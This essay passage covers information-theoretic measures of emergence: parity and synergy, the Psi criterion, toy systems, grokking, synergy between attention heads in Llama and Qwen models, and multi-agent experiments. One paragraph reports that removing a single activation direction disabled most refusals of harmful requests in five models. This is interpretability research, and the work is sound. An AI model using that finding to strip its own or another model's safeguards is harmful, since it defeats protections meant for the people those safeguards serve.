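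Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two fair coin tosses and $Y$ is their parity, which is 1 if exactly one of them is heads and 0 otherwise. Knowing one toss leaves $Y$ at fifty-fifty, so neither toss alone carries any information about it. Together the tosses determine $Y$, so they carry one bit of information about it, all of which is synergistic.

Most cases are less clear-cut. If $Y$ is 1 only when both tosses are heads, the two tosses together carry 0.81 bits about it. Riedl and Rosas calculate that 0.31 bits are synergistic under one definition. Another common definition sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two tosses' individual contributions, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure, and some of the properties they want from one are incompatible.

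For systems that change over time, Riedl and Rosas give a practical criterion. Let $V$ be a summary of the whole system now, such as an average, and let $V'$ be the same summary after a chosen delay. The present states of the parts are $X_1$ to $X_n$. With $I$ for the information that one variable carries about another, the score is

$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \big[\, I(X_1; V') + \dots + I(X_n; V') \,\big].$$

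A positive score means that the summary predicts its own future better than the parts' separate predictions do when added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts information shared between parts once for every part that has it.

### Where the tests could disagree

Three artificial systems show how this criterion compares with Berti and colleagues' questions. In each one, the summary is a single bit that never changes:

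| System | Summary predicts its future | Parts added up | $\Psi$ | Is there a short description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits that change at random, except that their parity stays the same | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 | Yes, the parity |
| Two identical bits that never change | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 | Yes, either bit |
| Twenty bits that change at random, except that an arbitrary table of about a million entries always gives the same answer for them | 1 bit | Almost 0 bits | About +1 | No, only the table |

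The tests give the same result for the first system. The parity is a simple variable that predicts its own future, and also knowing the individual bits does not improve the prediction.

The second system has a good coarse variable but no synergy. A cold magnet is similar, because you can usually tell from a single spin which way nearly all the others point. The direction of magnetisation is a standard example of an emergent property, yet its $\Psi$ would be strongly negative. Trained networks also have redundant parts, such as induction heads that can replace one another. A short rule might describe these heads well even if they carry mostly the same information.

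The third system has plenty of synergy, but its coarse variable has no definition shorter than a huge table. Carroll and Parola measure the length of the formula for the coarse-graining map, and by that measure this variable is about as far as possible from the pressure of a gas. Riedl and Rosas regard synergy as necessary for emergence and apply a positive $\Psi$ as a test for it, so this system would pass. It would fail Berti and colleagues' requirement for a compressed mechanism.

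The choice of parts matters as much as the choice of test. Parity is addition modulo 2, and the same reasoning applies to addition modulo 113. If both numbers are random, neither alone gives any information about their sum, but together they determine it, which makes about 6.8 bits of synergy. Every network that adds correctly has this much synergy between its inputs and its answer, whether it uses the Clock, the Pizza or a complete stored table. This synergy is a property of the task, so it can't distinguish between mechanisms, though synergy between internal units might. Riedl and Rosas accept that their theory doesn't determine which parts, outcome or delay to use, and ask researchers to show that a result holds under other reasonable choices.

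They also predict that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy, with synergy overtaking redundancy during the jump in test accuracy. Nanda's group found that the general circuit for modular addition forms over thousands of epochs before the jump. If synergy tracks that circuit, it should also start to rise well before the jump. Measuring synergy and the circuit's formation in the same training run would show whether the two approaches detect the same change.

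### Synergy between attention heads

Riedl and Rosas's main example inside language models comes from Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who recorded how strongly each attention head was active at each token and estimated the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads. In several model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late ones. Networks with random weights didn't show this pattern, so the pattern passes the control that interpretable-looking features failed.

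Disabling the synergistic heads also harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant heads did. This fits the theory, but redundant heads are by definition easier to do without, and the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. Comparing heads within the same layer would help separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

The measurements record only the strength of each head's output, not its content. They also cover only pairs of heads, so they would miss a pattern that appears only when three are considered together. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in a system's activity doesn't prove that its mechanism combines many parts, and that claims about mechanism need ablations or competing models. By Berti and colleagues' standard, the study identifies a promising region of the network but no variable that could replace the weights in a prediction.

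### Large models and agents

There is less internal evidence for larger models. The largest model that He and colleagues audited has 7.6 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Their audits of attention heads used tasks with one-token answers, such as a name. Their audits of refusal covered a longer behaviour but tested something simpler. In five models, removing a single direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. This shows that refusal depends on that direction, but not how the model recognises a harmful request.

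Berti and colleagues point to a few abilities for which researchers have begun to find internal mechanisms. One is abstract reasoning, where a circuit seems to convert words into symbols, find a pattern among them and then retrieve the right word. Berti and colleagues consider most of the abilities in Wei's catalogue untested, and the catalogue covers models that are now several years old.

Internal evidence is hard to obtain, partly because outsiders lack access to the internals of commercial models. Large models also have too many features to inspect by hand, and automated methods bring back the problems with plausible labels and flexible mappings. Explaining how a model found a new proof would also require accounting for thousands or millions of tokens of working. Much of the computation runs through that text, so no single pass through the network contains the whole mechanism.

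Agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools and acting on the results, add further complexity. Riedl tested groups of ten language-model agents for emergence. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups scored above zero on the practical criterion, but synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better only when their agents were also aligned on the goal.

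In that experiment, the parts are whole agents and the data are their guesses, so the result is internal evidence about the group but behavioural evidence about each model. The group's total had some predictability that the separate guesses lacked, but this doesn't show what any agent represented about the others. To find that out, researchers would need to record and alter the agents' activations during play and check whether the group's coordination changes.
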